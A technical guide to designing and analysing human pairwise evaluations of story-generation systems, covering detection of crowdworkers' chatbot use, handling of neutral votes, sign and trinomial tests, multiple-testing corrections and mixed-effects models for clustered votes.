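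This doesn't settle why general readers disagreed with one another. If half of them chose at random and the rest chose AI 65% of the time, the overall win rate would still be about 57%. Kappa on style rose from 0.10 to 0.26 after fine-tuning, which suggests that the texts were partly responsible for the disagreement. The study recruited and screened readers the same way in both experiments, so carelessness was probably similar, yet readers agreed more when one passage was a clearly better imitation.

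The teachers in the 2021 study allow a cleaner comparison because the same careful people rated the same stories on several criteria. Their agreement on GPT-2's stories was 0.54 for relevance and −0.07 for likability. Carelessness would have lowered both figures, so the gap probably arises because people enjoy different things, whereas whether a story follows its prompt is largely a matter of fact.

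But careful readers make mistakes too. Karpinska and colleagues brought two of the teachers together to discuss 60 of their sharpest disagreements over grammar, coherence and relevance. Before the discussion, the teachers rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted an earlier rating. After the discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories and attributed the remaining disagreements to one teacher being stricter. They may have reached some of that agreement out of politeness, but many of the disagreements arose because one teacher had missed something, such as a fact about the world that made the story make sense.

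The invented group could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If workers are careless | If tastes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Check pairs with a known answer | Many failures | Few failures |
| The same pair again some days later, in the opposite order | Frequent changes of mind | Mostly the same choice |
| Votes from people who read slowly, taken alone | Agreement rises | Agreement stays low |
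| One half of a worker's votes used to predict the other half | No pattern | A pattern, such as always choosing the livelier plot |
| Different criteria | Low agreement on all of them | Low agreement mainly on enjoyment |

Showing a worker the same pair twice is the most direct test of consistency, but workers can look consistent because they remember their first vote. Frequent changes are therefore good evidence that the worker is careless or the texts are nearly tied, but consistent votes are weaker evidence that they reflect the worker's taste. Predicting some of a worker's votes from the rest avoids the memory problem but needs more than 20 pairs per worker to work well.

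If workers are careless, the group should remove the worst of them under a rule set in advance, or give more weight to reliable ones, and A's lead will probably grow. If tastes differ, more screening won't produce agreement. The 57.5% win rate then describes a divided readership, and the group would learn more by finding out which readers prefer B.

### Workers who answer with AI

Careless workers, who used to click at random, can now also paste both stories into a chatbot and ask which is better. Studies from 2023 estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models in a summarization task, according to Xu and Malkin. Their own figures of 8% and 84% are among the most recent.

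Those figures are for written answers. Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied text from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. They could not verify who had actually used it. Anyone who answered yes to the question about AI without reading it would also be counted, which may inflate the Mechanical Turk figure.

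A vote on a pair includes no text to examine, but the group can still record whether a worker copied a story or kept leaving the page, though people leave pages for many reasons. It can also ask for a short written reason on a few pairs. An AI-written reason doesn't prove that AI chose the story. In the survey, suspected AI users answered a simple multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else. Xu and Malkin found that all the chatbots they tried answered it correctly, so they suspect that these participants used AI for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, a vote submitted with a pasted explanation may be random.

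Open questions with no obvious purpose also helped distinguish suspected AI users from other participants. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. These patterns will change with each new model, so they are a better reason to look closer at a worker's answers than to refuse pay.

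Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. On Prolific, suspected users fell from four in 50 to none when participants were simply asked not to use AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the request is easy to add. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

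They found no one using a browser agent, a program that operates web pages by itself, but they collected their data before such agents were generally available. When they tried three companies' agents on their survey, the agents often said they were AI and declined to answer. The question "Are you an AI system?" is therefore worth including in the questionnaire, though it won't stop an agent whose user has told it to lie.

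AI votes can also make the data look more reliable than it is. If three workers ask the same chatbot about the same pair, they will often get the same answer, which raises agreement. In the survey, the written answers of suspected AI users were more alike than other people's. A kappa far above what careful readers usually reach on stories is therefore suspicious.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice tasks like this one. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how much their answers reveal about other workers' answers. In the invented study, the group could have a chatbot judge all 100 pairs, then test whether workers agree with one another beyond what the chatbot's choices explain. The test would be weak with only 20 votes per worker and low agreement even among honest readers, so it is better suited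 to a study with thousands of votes.

### Repeating a study

There is little evidence on whether human evaluations give similar results when repeated, partly because researchers often can't repeat them. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that many evaluations can't be reproduced in full because papers leave out essential facts about the judges, materials, instructions and procedures. One of those papers, by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), lists the obstacles in its title as "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

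In studies that have been repeated, whether the results held depended on the design. Karpinska and colleagues' three identical runs gave averages different enough to change the conclusion about GPT-2. When they repeated the teachers' experiment with the three teachers from Upwork, the conclusion held. Human stories again scored higher on coherence (4.55 against 3.99), relevance and likability, with no difference in grammar. The new teachers gave noticeably higher scores overall, so the gap between human and machine was more stable than the scores themselves, which is another reason to have the same people judge both systems.

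Chakrabarty and colleagues count a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support for their findings. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The general readers in the study also tended to prefer AI prose. However, newspaper readers who choose to take a quiz differ from paid workers, and the quiz used different passages. It therefore supports the broad finding that many readers like AI prose, but doesn't test the study's specific figures.

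Repeating the invented study with new workers and new prompts would almost certainly not produce the same 138 to 102 split. The repeat is better judged by whether A still leads, and by a margin consistent with the first study's confidence interval.

### What to disclose

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported about 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks and the number of items for 86%. They included the guidelines people followed for only 34%, and reported people's language proficiency for 24% and any training for 19%. Reporting improved over time, but papers that evaluated models consistently gave less detail than papers that built datasets. There was no clear jump in reporting after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

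Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, provide a standard form for these details. For the invented study, some of the main entries would look like this:

| The datasheet asks for | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| How the researchers selected the outputs | A script drew 100 prompts at random; each system wrote one story per prompt, and the group discarded none |
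| Number and kind of judges, recruitment and exclusion rules | 15 paid non-experts from Prolific with English as their first language; two others failed the check pairs, and the group replaced them |
| Training | Two practice pairs with explained answers |
| Quality checks | Four check pairs, and a minimum of 60 seconds per pair |
| What judges saw | Screenshots of every page |
| The exact question and definition | "Which story hangs together better?", with the full definition |
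| Possible answers | Left story, right story, no clear difference in coherence |
| How answers became a score | A's share of the 240 decisive votes; the 60 neutral votes appear separately |
| Agreement | Fleiss' kappa over the three votes on each pair |
| Statistics | The power calculation, the test and the size of the difference |

The exact wording matters most for a criterion like coherence, which workers interpret in different ways. Shimorina and Belz also ask for a link to the outputs and the evaluation tools. Others can then use the stories to rerun the study, or read 20 pairs to see what the workers were choosing between.

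The form's questions on experimental design don't cover presentation order, and the form predates the spread of chatbots. The group should also report how it shuffled the stories, how long workers took per pair, how it tried to detect AI use and how many workers it suspected of using AI. Kunilovskaya and colleagues would add pay and language proficiency. If the group published the individual votes, with worker names replaced by codes, others could try a different way of counting neutral votes or a stricter time limit.

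*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet before the study begins. This is particularly useful for exclusion rules such as the time limit, which the group could otherwise set at whatever value gives A the biggest lead.

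## Testing a difference between two systems

The group in the invented example wants to know whether A's lead of 138 to 102 on coherence could be due to chance. Before testing this, it must decide whether to count every vote or to combine the three votes on each pair into one verdict and count the verdicts.

### Counting votes or majorities

Counting votes gives A 57.5% of the decisive ones. Under a majority decision, a pair goes to the story with at least two of the three votes, and A's win rate is its share of the pairs. This usually gives the leading system a higher figure. Suppose workers have no neutral option and each vote independently favours A with probability p. A can win a pair with all three votes, or with two of them in three possible ways, so its chance of winning is

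p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each worker independently prefers A's story with probability p = 0.575, the majority of three votes favors A with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.190 + 0.422, or about 0.61. Five votes per pair would raise this to 64%, and 101 votes to about 94%, even though readers' preference for A hasn't changed. A win rate based on majorities therefore can't be compared with one based on individual votes, or with one based on a different number of votes per pair. The gap between the majority and individual-vote win rates also depends on how often workers agree. If all three always chose the same story, both rates would be 57.5%.

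*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) presents a tool for developing characters before writing a story, and reports both individual judgments and majority votes. Three professional writers compared 30 of the tool's stories with stories by plain GPT-4.1. Of their 90 individual judgments, 84.4% favoured the tool for characterization and 73.3% favoured it overall. By majority vote, the tool won 96.7% of the pairs for characterization and 83.3% overall. If each judgment independently had a 73.3% chance of favouring the tool, a majority of three would favour it 82% of the time, so taking the majority accounts for most of the ten-point gap in the overall figures.

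The tool won 25 of the 30 pairs by majority and the baseline won none, which leaves five pairs without a majority. Three raters choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so some raters must have given a third answer in those five pairs. The paper describes no neutral option in its method and reports no count of neutral votes, so readers can't tell how many of the 24 judgments that didn't favour the tool favoured the baseline.

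With a neutral option, a pair can also get one vote for A, one for B and one neutral. If the votes in the invented study were independent, the 100 pairs would divide roughly like this:

| Result for the pair | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| At least two votes for A | 44 |
| At least two votes for B | 27 |
| At least two neutral votes | 10 |
| One vote of each kind | 19 |

The group should record the 19 split pairs as having no majority, rather than drop them without saying so or break the ties at random. It should also keep them apart from the 10 pairs with a neutral majority, because a split vote doesn't mean that most workers had no preference. A fourth worker could break some of the ties, but only under a rule the group set in advance, and that worker might vote neutral too.

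A would win 44 of the 71 pairs with a winner, or 62%, which looks better than 57.5%. But the evidence is weaker, because taking the majority discards information. The test described below gives a p-value of about 0.06 for these pairs, compared with 0.024 for the individual votes. Counting all the votes is usually better, provided the analysis accounts for having several votes on the same two stories.

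### The sign test

If the null hypothesis holds, the 240 decisive votes behave like 240 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of exactly k votes for A is

P(k) = C(240, k) / 2²⁴⁰

where C(240, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes go to A. Adding up P(138), P(139) and so on to P(240) gives about 0.012, the probability that A leads by at least this much. B could have led by the same amount, so the group doubles the result and gets a p-value of about 0.024. This is the sign test, an exact binomial test on the decisive votes.

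A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer and needs only a calculator. A should get 120 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(240 × 0.25), or 7.7. It got 138, which is 18 more. Subtracting half a vote, because votes come in whole numbers, gives z = 17.5 / 7.7 = 2.26 and again a p-value of about 0.024.

Like every p-value in this section, this one assumes that the votes are independent. They aren't quite, so the real evidence is probably weaker.

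The 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from about 51% to 64%. A is probably ahead, but its true lead could be anything from barely noticeable to large.

The test is still valid when the neutral votes are ignored. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use the same test to decide whether a modified AI system passes more tasks than the current one, leaving out the tasks that both pass or both fail. If the modification is no improvement, it wins each remaining task with a probability of at most one half, so the p-value is valid for any number of ties. If every task is a tie, they set the p-value to 1.

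The sign test also works with small samples because it is exact, whereas a chi-square approximation can be inaccurate. *COS(M+O)S* (2025), a paper on generating story plots, collected 30 votes from eight participants and ran no significance test because the sample was small. A sign test on a split of 21 to 9 would have given a p-value of 0.043. The votes covered only four pairs of plots, which is a more serious problem than the small number of votes.

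### Three ways to treat neutral votes

The sign test drops the 60 neutral votes. The group could instead count each one as half a vote for each system, or keep them as a third kind of answer.

With half-votes, A has 138 + 30 = 168 of 300, or 56%. The standard deviation of A's total is about 7.7 votes if the systems are equally good, so z is (168 − 150) / 7.7, or about 2.3, and the p-value is about 0.02. Putting 168 and 300 into the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is too high. The sign test treats every vote as a coin toss that adds 0 or 1 to A's total, so it overstates the standard deviation, at 8.7 votes, because neutral votes always add exactly one half.

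The mistake often makes little difference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) compared human and machine translations using two-tailed sign tests that excluded ties. Adding half the ties to the successes and all of them to the trials didn't change any of its significance levels.

The trinomial test keeps neutral votes separate. Its null hypothesis is that A and B are equally likely to get a vote, while a neutral vote has its own probability, p₀. Each system then has a probability of (1 − p₀)/2. The test statistic is the difference between the two vote counts, D = N_A − N_B. For n votes and a difference d of zero or more,

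P(D = d) = Σₖ [n! / ((d + k)! k! (n − d − 2k)!)] × [(1 − p₀)/2]^(d + 2k) × p₀^(n − d − 2k)

Here k is the number of votes for B, d + k is the number for A, and the other n − d − 2k votes are neutral. The sum covers every k for which no count is negative. The group estimates p₀ from its data as 60/300 = 0.2, adds up the probabilities for differences of 36 or more, and doubles the total.

With 300 votes, the normal approximation is accurate enough:

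z = (N_A − N_B) / √(N_A + N_B) = 36 / √240 ≈ 2.3

The p-value is about 0.02. In samples this large, the sign test and the trinomial test nearly always give the same result, because the number of neutral votes cancels out of the formula.

The tests can disagree when there are few decisive votes. Suppose a pilot of 20 votes has five for A, none for B and 15 neutral. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 and the trinomial test gives 0.04. The sign test takes the number of decisive votes as fixed at five, so its p-value can't fall below 0.06 even when all five favor the same system. The trinomial test allows for the fact that more workers might have had a preference. However, it treats the estimated p₀ as exact, which is risky with only 20 votes.

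Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, chose the trinomial test because they had many ties. They asked AI researchers and practitioners which of two kinds of statistical model was easier to use, and most answered "neither". Of the rest, 13 chose the new kind and one chose the standard kind. They report a one-tailed p-value of 0.0009. The sign test gives the same figure to four decimal places, so using the trinomial test made no practical difference.

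The three treatments describe slightly different things:

| Neutral votes | A's result | p-value | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 57.5% of 240 votes | 0.024 | Which way votes go when workers have a preference |
| Half a vote each | 56% of 300 votes | 0.02 | A's share if the undecided votes divided evenly |
| Kept separate | 46% to 34%, a lead of 12 points | 0.02 | How much more often workers choose A than B, out of all votes |

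A received only 46% of all votes, so none of these results shows that most readings favoured A. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) includes a pessimistic method that counts ties against one of the two systems. Counting them against A would turn its lead into a loss. The method is too strict for deciding which system readers prefer, but it's the right check for a claim such as "readers choose A more than half the time".

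### Why the neutral votes must be reported

Suppose the study had collected 6,000 neutral votes and the same 138 votes for A and 102 for B. The sign test would still give a p-value of 0.024, and A would still have 57.5% of the decisive votes. But A's lead across all votes would be only 0.6 percentage points, and workers would have seen no difference about 96% of the time. Readers can't distinguish this study from the original one unless the group reports the neutral votes.

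In a real example from the translation recommendations, raters compared the fluency of human and machine translations, first as isolated sentences and then as whole documents. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages and test results.

| Fluency votes | For the human translation | For the machine translation | Ties | Human share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 | 61.6% |
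| Documents | 99 | 44 | 57 | 69.2% |

When raters saw whole documents, the human translations' share of all votes fell slightly, from 51.0% to 49.5%. The machine translations lost votes because more raters called a tie. The last column can therefore give the false impression that context made raters like the human translations more. The paper correctly reports that context reduced the preference for machine translation without increasing the preference for human translation, which the decisive votes alone wouldn't show.

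Dropping ties also makes close comparisons look less close. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. The median share of ties was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across those with a preference margin of at most 10 percentage points. Counting each tie as half a vote for each system multiplies the margin by the share of decisive votes, so the margin in the invented study falls from 7.5 points to 6.

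*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) gives the number of votes for the human translation and the total excluding ties. Readers can repeat its sign tests from these two numbers, but they need the total including ties to work out how many ties there were. It is simplest to print all three counts, as in "138 for A, 102 for B, 60 neutral".

The number of ties each worker calls also matters. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), one rater called no ties when judging the accuracy of whole documents, while another called 15 in 50. Dropping ties would give the first rater more influence on the result, although both judged carefully enough to miss very few check items.

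### Modelling the neutral votes

A different approach is to fit a model to all three counts. *Squibs* (Dras, 2015), a short article on evaluating pairwise preference judgments, points language researchers to statistical methods from sensory testing, where people compare foods and other products. It applies one such method, the log-linear Bradley–Terry model, to language data.

The model describes the logarithm of each expected count. A version with ties looks like this:

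log(expected votes for A) = μ + (λ_A − λ_B)

log(expected votes for B) = μ − (λ_A − λ_B)

log(expected neutral votes) = μ + γ

Here μ sets the overall number of votes, λ_A and λ_B are the strengths of the systems, and γ describes how readily workers vote neutral. With two systems, the group can solve this by hand. The difference in strength is half of ln(138/102), or 0.15, and γ is −0.68. Testing whether the difference is zero gives z ≈ 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.02, close to the results of the simpler tests.

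The model adds little to a single comparison between two systems. It becomes useful when a study has more systems, or when researchers want to know whether the preference differs between kinds of prompt or kinds of worker. It then gives neutral votes their own term, so researchers don't have to drop them or divide them between the systems.

### Correcting for several criteria

At the 0.05 level, a test on two equally good systems has up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If researchers test four unrelated criteria, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Votes on different criteria are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but it stays above 5% unless the votes match almost perfectly.

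The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With four criteria, a p-value has to be at most 0.0125 to count as significant. Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same protection but can find more differences. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. They stop at the first p-value above its limit and treat that one and all larger ones as not significant.

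Suppose the group tested four criteria without choosing a primary one, and 0.024 for coherence was the smallest p-value. Holm's method compares it with 0.0125 and stops immediately, so none of the four results counts as significant. But the outcome for coherence also depends on the other criteria:

| Criterion | p-value | Limit under Holm's method | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.003 | 0.0125 | Yes |
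| Enjoyment | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Coherence | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Grammar | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The coherence votes are the same in both cases, but with these other results, Holm's method has already found differences in relevance and enjoyment, so only two tests could still produce a first false positive. Bonferroni's correction would not find a significant difference in coherence in either case. Both methods remain valid when criteria are correlated.

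If the group named coherence as its primary criterion before collecting votes, it can compare 0.024 with 0.05 and correct only the secondary results.

A one-tailed test halves the p-value, which can also decide whether a result is significant. The p-value for coherence would fall to 0.012, just below Holm's strictest limit. A one-tailed test is justified only if the group chose it in advance and would treat a win for B, however large, the same as no difference. That's rarely true when B is the existing system, because a clear loss for the new system would be a reason to keep B.

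*Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (2021) had workers choose between stories from its own system, EDGAR, and an older one. They picked EDGAR about twice as often on each of five questions. The binomial test suits forced choices, and the paper used a one-tailed version. The p-values were at most 0.013 for four questions and 0.052 for the fifth, which was about whether the story made sense. The paper calls all five results significant, but 0.052 is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10.

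With five questions, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.01. The four smaller p-values would all fail if each were exactly 0.013, but would all pass if one were at most 0.01 and another at most 0.0125, so the paper should have given each p-value exactly. EDGAR probably won, since the votes favored it on every question, but the evidence is weaker than five significant results suggest.

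These corrections don't cover the case where a group reads the votes, changes A to suit the same prompts and then tests it on them again. Sun, Zeng and colleagues studied this problem in AI systems that improve themselves. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a classification program, and a fixed set of examples was used to test which ones to keep. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes did not improve results on new data. The paper's own method accepted no false improvements. It revealed only whether a change had passed, and it set stricter limits to cover every possible history of decisions. The group in our invented example can more easily avoid the problem by using new prompts for the final comparison.

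### Tests that don't fit the votes

Researchers sometimes use tests designed for other kinds of data. The C2PO study reports a "paired Mann-Whitney U test" for each of its six questions, but this name is contradictory. The Mann-Whitney test compares scores from two independent groups, such as ratings of A's stories from 90 people and ratings of B's stories from 90 others. It ranks all 180 scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The usual test for paired scores is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

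A choice between two stories is a single observation. To run a Mann–Whitney test on choices, researchers have to turn each one into two scores, for example 1 for the chosen story and 0 for the other. In the invented study, A would have 138 ones and 102 zeros, and B would have 102 ones and 138 zeros. The test would treat these 480 scores as independent, although A's scores completely determine B's. It would give a z of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001, compared with 0.024 from the sign test. If the two systems were equally good, the test would still give a significant result about one time in six instead of one in 20.

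If Ammanabrolu and colleagues actually ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, their results are probably fine. Each decisive vote would produce a difference of +1 or −1, so the differences would all tie in rank and the test would give almost the same result as a sign test.

The choice between the two tests matters most when results are close. Each comparison in the paper had between 82 and 90 participants. With 90 decisive votes, a sign test requires a split of at least 55 to 35 for a p-value below 0.05, whereas a Mann–Whitney test requires only 52 to 38. The paper doesn't give the vote counts, so readers can't check whether the choice of test affected its results.

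The study also ran 24 tests, covering six questions, two older systems and two genres. Its main text mentions no correction for multiple testing. Twenty tests were significant at the 0.05 level, far more than would be expected by chance if the systems were equally good, so C2PO was probably better on at least some questions. But Holm's correction requires the smallest of 24 p-values to be no more than about 0.002, and readers can't tell from "p < 0.05" alone which results would pass.

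A chi-square test of A against B should leave out the neutral votes. The group has 138 and 102 votes for the two systems and 60 neutral votes, so it should compare 138 and 102 with 120 each, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Comparing all three counts with an equal split of 100 each gives a p-value below 0.000001, mostly because fewer than a third of the votes are neutral. That result would still be highly significant if A and B had 120 votes each.

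### How large is the preference?

A p-value depends on both the size of the preference and the number of votes. If A won 51% of 24,000 independent votes, the p-value would be about 0.002, but hardly any reader would notice the difference. If A won 14 of 20 votes (70%), the difference might be large, yet the p-value would be about 0.12. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn that a statistically significant difference may not matter in practice. They recommend converting choices into a scale on which a difference of one unit means that 75% of observers choose the better item. On that scale, A's 57.5% is a difference of just under 0.3 units.

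The group should therefore report the win rate and its confidence interval with the p-value, and decide in advance how large a preference would matter. Suppose A costs more to run and is worth using only if it wins more than 55% of decisive votes. The group can repeat the binomial test with 0.55 in place of 0.5, which gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.24. The study thus gives some evidence that readers prefer A, but little evidence that A would win more than 55% of decisive votes.

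A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the systems are equal either, as Lee points out. If the relevance votes had split 126 to 114, the p-value would be about 0.48, but the confidence interval for A's share of the votes would run from about 46% to 59%. A could still be clearly better on relevance, or slightly worse. To claim that the systems are practically equal, the group would need the whole interval to lie within a range where it had decided the difference was too small to matter, such as 47% to 53%.

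## Allowing for repeated workers and repeated prompts

The sign test's p-value of 0.024 for coherence assumes that the 240 decisive votes are independent. But the group has only 15 workers and 100 pairs of stories, so each worker and each pair affects several votes. A worker who loves fast plots may choose A's story 13 times out of 16. If B's story for the dentist prompt happens to break off mid-scene, all three workers who read it will probably vote for A. The second and third of those votes add little evidence, because they mostly reflect the same unlucky story.

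Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that comparisons are independent when a different person makes each one, but probably not when one person makes several. A leads 138 to 102 in either case, but dependence changes how likely a lead that large would be if the systems were equally good.

### The design effect

Votes that share a worker, or share a prompt, form a cluster. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a win rate:

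design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of decisive votes in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, sharing a worker or prompt makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all the votes in a cluster are the same, so the cluster provides only as much information as a single vote.

If ρ is 0.05 for workers, each worker's chance of choosing A typically lies about 11 percentage points above or below the average of 57.5%. If ρ is 0.3 for prompts, the chance of A winning a vote typically varies by about 27 points from one pair to another. To correct the test, the group divides z by the square root of the design effect.

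| What the votes share | m | ρ | Design effect | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1 | 2.32 | 0.02 |
| A prompt | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| A worker | 16 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| Either | – | – | 2.17 | 1.58 | 0.11 |

The last row adds the two increases, 0.42 and 0.75, as a rough approximation. On these assumptions, the 240 votes are equivalent to about 111 independent ones, and the confidence interval for A's win rate widens from 51–64% to 48–67%. If the systems were equal, a test that ignored the clusters would find a significant difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

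Unequal workloads make this worse. Suppose three workers cast 40 decisive votes each and the other 12 cast 10 each. The average is still 16, but a typical vote comes from a busier worker. The group should replace m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of votes. This gives 25 and raises the design effect for workers from 1.75 to 2.2.

The group needs the prompt correction if it wants to make a claim about stories in general. If it only cares about these 200 stories, the effect of each story is part of what it wants to measure, so it needs only the worker correction.

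### How often the problem produces false positives

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 58 papers published from 2017 to 2019. Of these evaluations, 47 reported no statistical analysis, and 34 used a t-test or an analysis of variance, both of which assume independent judgements. Only 26 fully described how judges were assigned to texts. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether "100 summaries with three judgements each" involved three judges or 300.

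They then ran their own evaluations on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, one from each of four systems and one reference summary. Prolific workers judged either coherence or repetition, and either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked an article's five summaries from best to worst. The articles were divided into 20 blocks of five, and three workers judged each block, with no worker judging more than one. Each task therefore had 60 workers and 1,500 judgements.

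| Task and method in Steen and Markert | Agreement on single texts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence but less reliable for repetition. Most summaries got a 7 for repetition, meaning they had none, yet workers who ranked them couldn't declare a tie. Steen and Markert suspect many of those rankings were arbitrary, and some workers told them the summaries were hard to rank.

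To measure split-half reliability, they randomly divided the judgements into two halves with no workers or articles in common, calculated each system's average in both halves, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 1,000 times. Reliability is high even though workers often disagreed about single summaries, because each half has about 150 judgements per system and individual differences mostly cancel out. If the choice of system explained only 10% of the variation in single ratings, the average of 150 independent ratings would still have a reliability of (150 × 0.1) / (1 + 149 × 0.1), or about 0.94.

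So low agreement doesn't by itself make a comparison of systems unreliable. But the five sets of summaries differed a lot, with average coherence ratings from 3.5 to 5.3. Two closely matched systems could easily swap ranks between halves.

To measure false positives, Steen and Markert simulated studies in which no system was better than another:

1. They fitted a statistical model to the real ratings, which estimated how much workers differed in strictness and in which systems they preferred, and how much articles differed.
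2. They set the average differences between systems to zero but kept the differences between workers and between articles.
3. They generated artificial ratings for 100 articles, with three judgements per summary, and varied the total number of workers from 3 to 300.
4. They applied ordinary significance tests and counted how often p fell below 0.05, over 2,000 trials for each design.

With three workers judging everything, the tests found a false difference in about 40% of trials, when the nominal rate was 5%. With 60 workers, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each worker judged a single article and the test used the average for each article.

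Under the design effect formula, these rates imply a ρ for workers of about 0.045 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, though shared articles may account for part of the second figure. The invented study's value of 0.05 is therefore realistic for ratings of this kind, but pairwise votes on stories could have a different ρ.

### A model with worker and prompt effects

A logistic mixed-effects model estimates A's advantage while allowing for differences between workers and between prompts:

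log(P / (1 − P)) = β + uᵢ + vⱼ

P is the probability that worker i chooses A's story for prompt j. β is A's general advantage, uᵢ is how much more worker i likes A's stories than the average worker does, and vⱼ is how much better A did on prompt j than usual. The model treats the u's and v's as random draws from two normal distributions with mean zero, and estimates the variance of each.

The group would use it like this:

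1. Make a table with one row per decisive vote, containing a 1 for A or a 0 for B, the worker's code and the prompt's code.
2. Fit the model. In the notation of R, a statistics program, it is `chose_A ~ 1 + (1 | worker) + (1 | prompt)`.
3. Test whether β is zero, and convert β and its confidence interval into win rates with 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).
4. Report the two variances along with the result.

The converted win rate describes an average worker reading an average pair, so it is usually slightly further from 50% than A's share of the votes.

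*PLURAL* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with values in different countries, used almost the same formula for a blind pairwise evaluation, with an added effect for country. The aligned model had a 66% chance of beating the unmodified one (z = 4.26). Researchers can also model other differences between judges. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) let both order bias and opinion of each system vary by listener.

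Leaving out the worker effect can change a study's conclusions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories on six questions, with no neutral option. The pairs covered three match-ups between models, giving 18 results based on 140 votes each. In one match-up, readers preferred GPT-5 overall to the older GPT-4o in 60% of votes. Treating those votes as independent would give a confidence interval of about 52% to 68%, but the mixed model's interval ran from 43% to 78%, which includes 50%.

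Resampling only the story pairs gave an interval that excluded 50% for ten of the 18 results. Resampling only the readers excluded it for five, and so did the mixed model. Readers varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18 fits. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same pair was 0.03, a tenth of the value assumed for the invented study. With a correlation of 0.03, the invented study's p-value would be about 0.08, almost entirely because of the workers.

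*Who and What?* (2026) found something similar when it repeated an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of human annotations. Every effect that was significant in a model with only item effects disappeared once the model also included annotator effects.

The mixed model estimates a variance poorly when there is little data about it. In six of the 18 fits, the study of psychological depth estimated the variance between pairs as exactly zero. The pairs may still have differed, since 20 pairs with seven either-or votes each give only a rough estimate of how much they differ, but the model calculates its interval as if they were all alike. The invented group would have to estimate the variance between workers from 15 people, which is possible but imprecise. With three workers, the estimate would be close to worthless, and the same concern applies to *PLURAL*'s country effect, which is based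 on three countries.

### Clustered standard errors

The group can instead keep A's simple share of the votes and correct only its standard error, in this case for workers:

1. Score each decisive vote 1 for A and 0 for B, then subtract the average, 0.575.
2. Add up the results for each worker. Someone who chose A in 13 of 16 votes has a total of 13 − 9.2 = 3.8.
3. Square the 15 totals and add them together.
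4. Take the square root and divide by 240.

If the workers' votes were independent, the squared totals would add up to about 59 and the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points. If ρ is 0.05, they add up to about 103 and the standard error is 4.2 points. The group can use this method without knowing ρ or assuming that workers' tastes follow a normal distribution.

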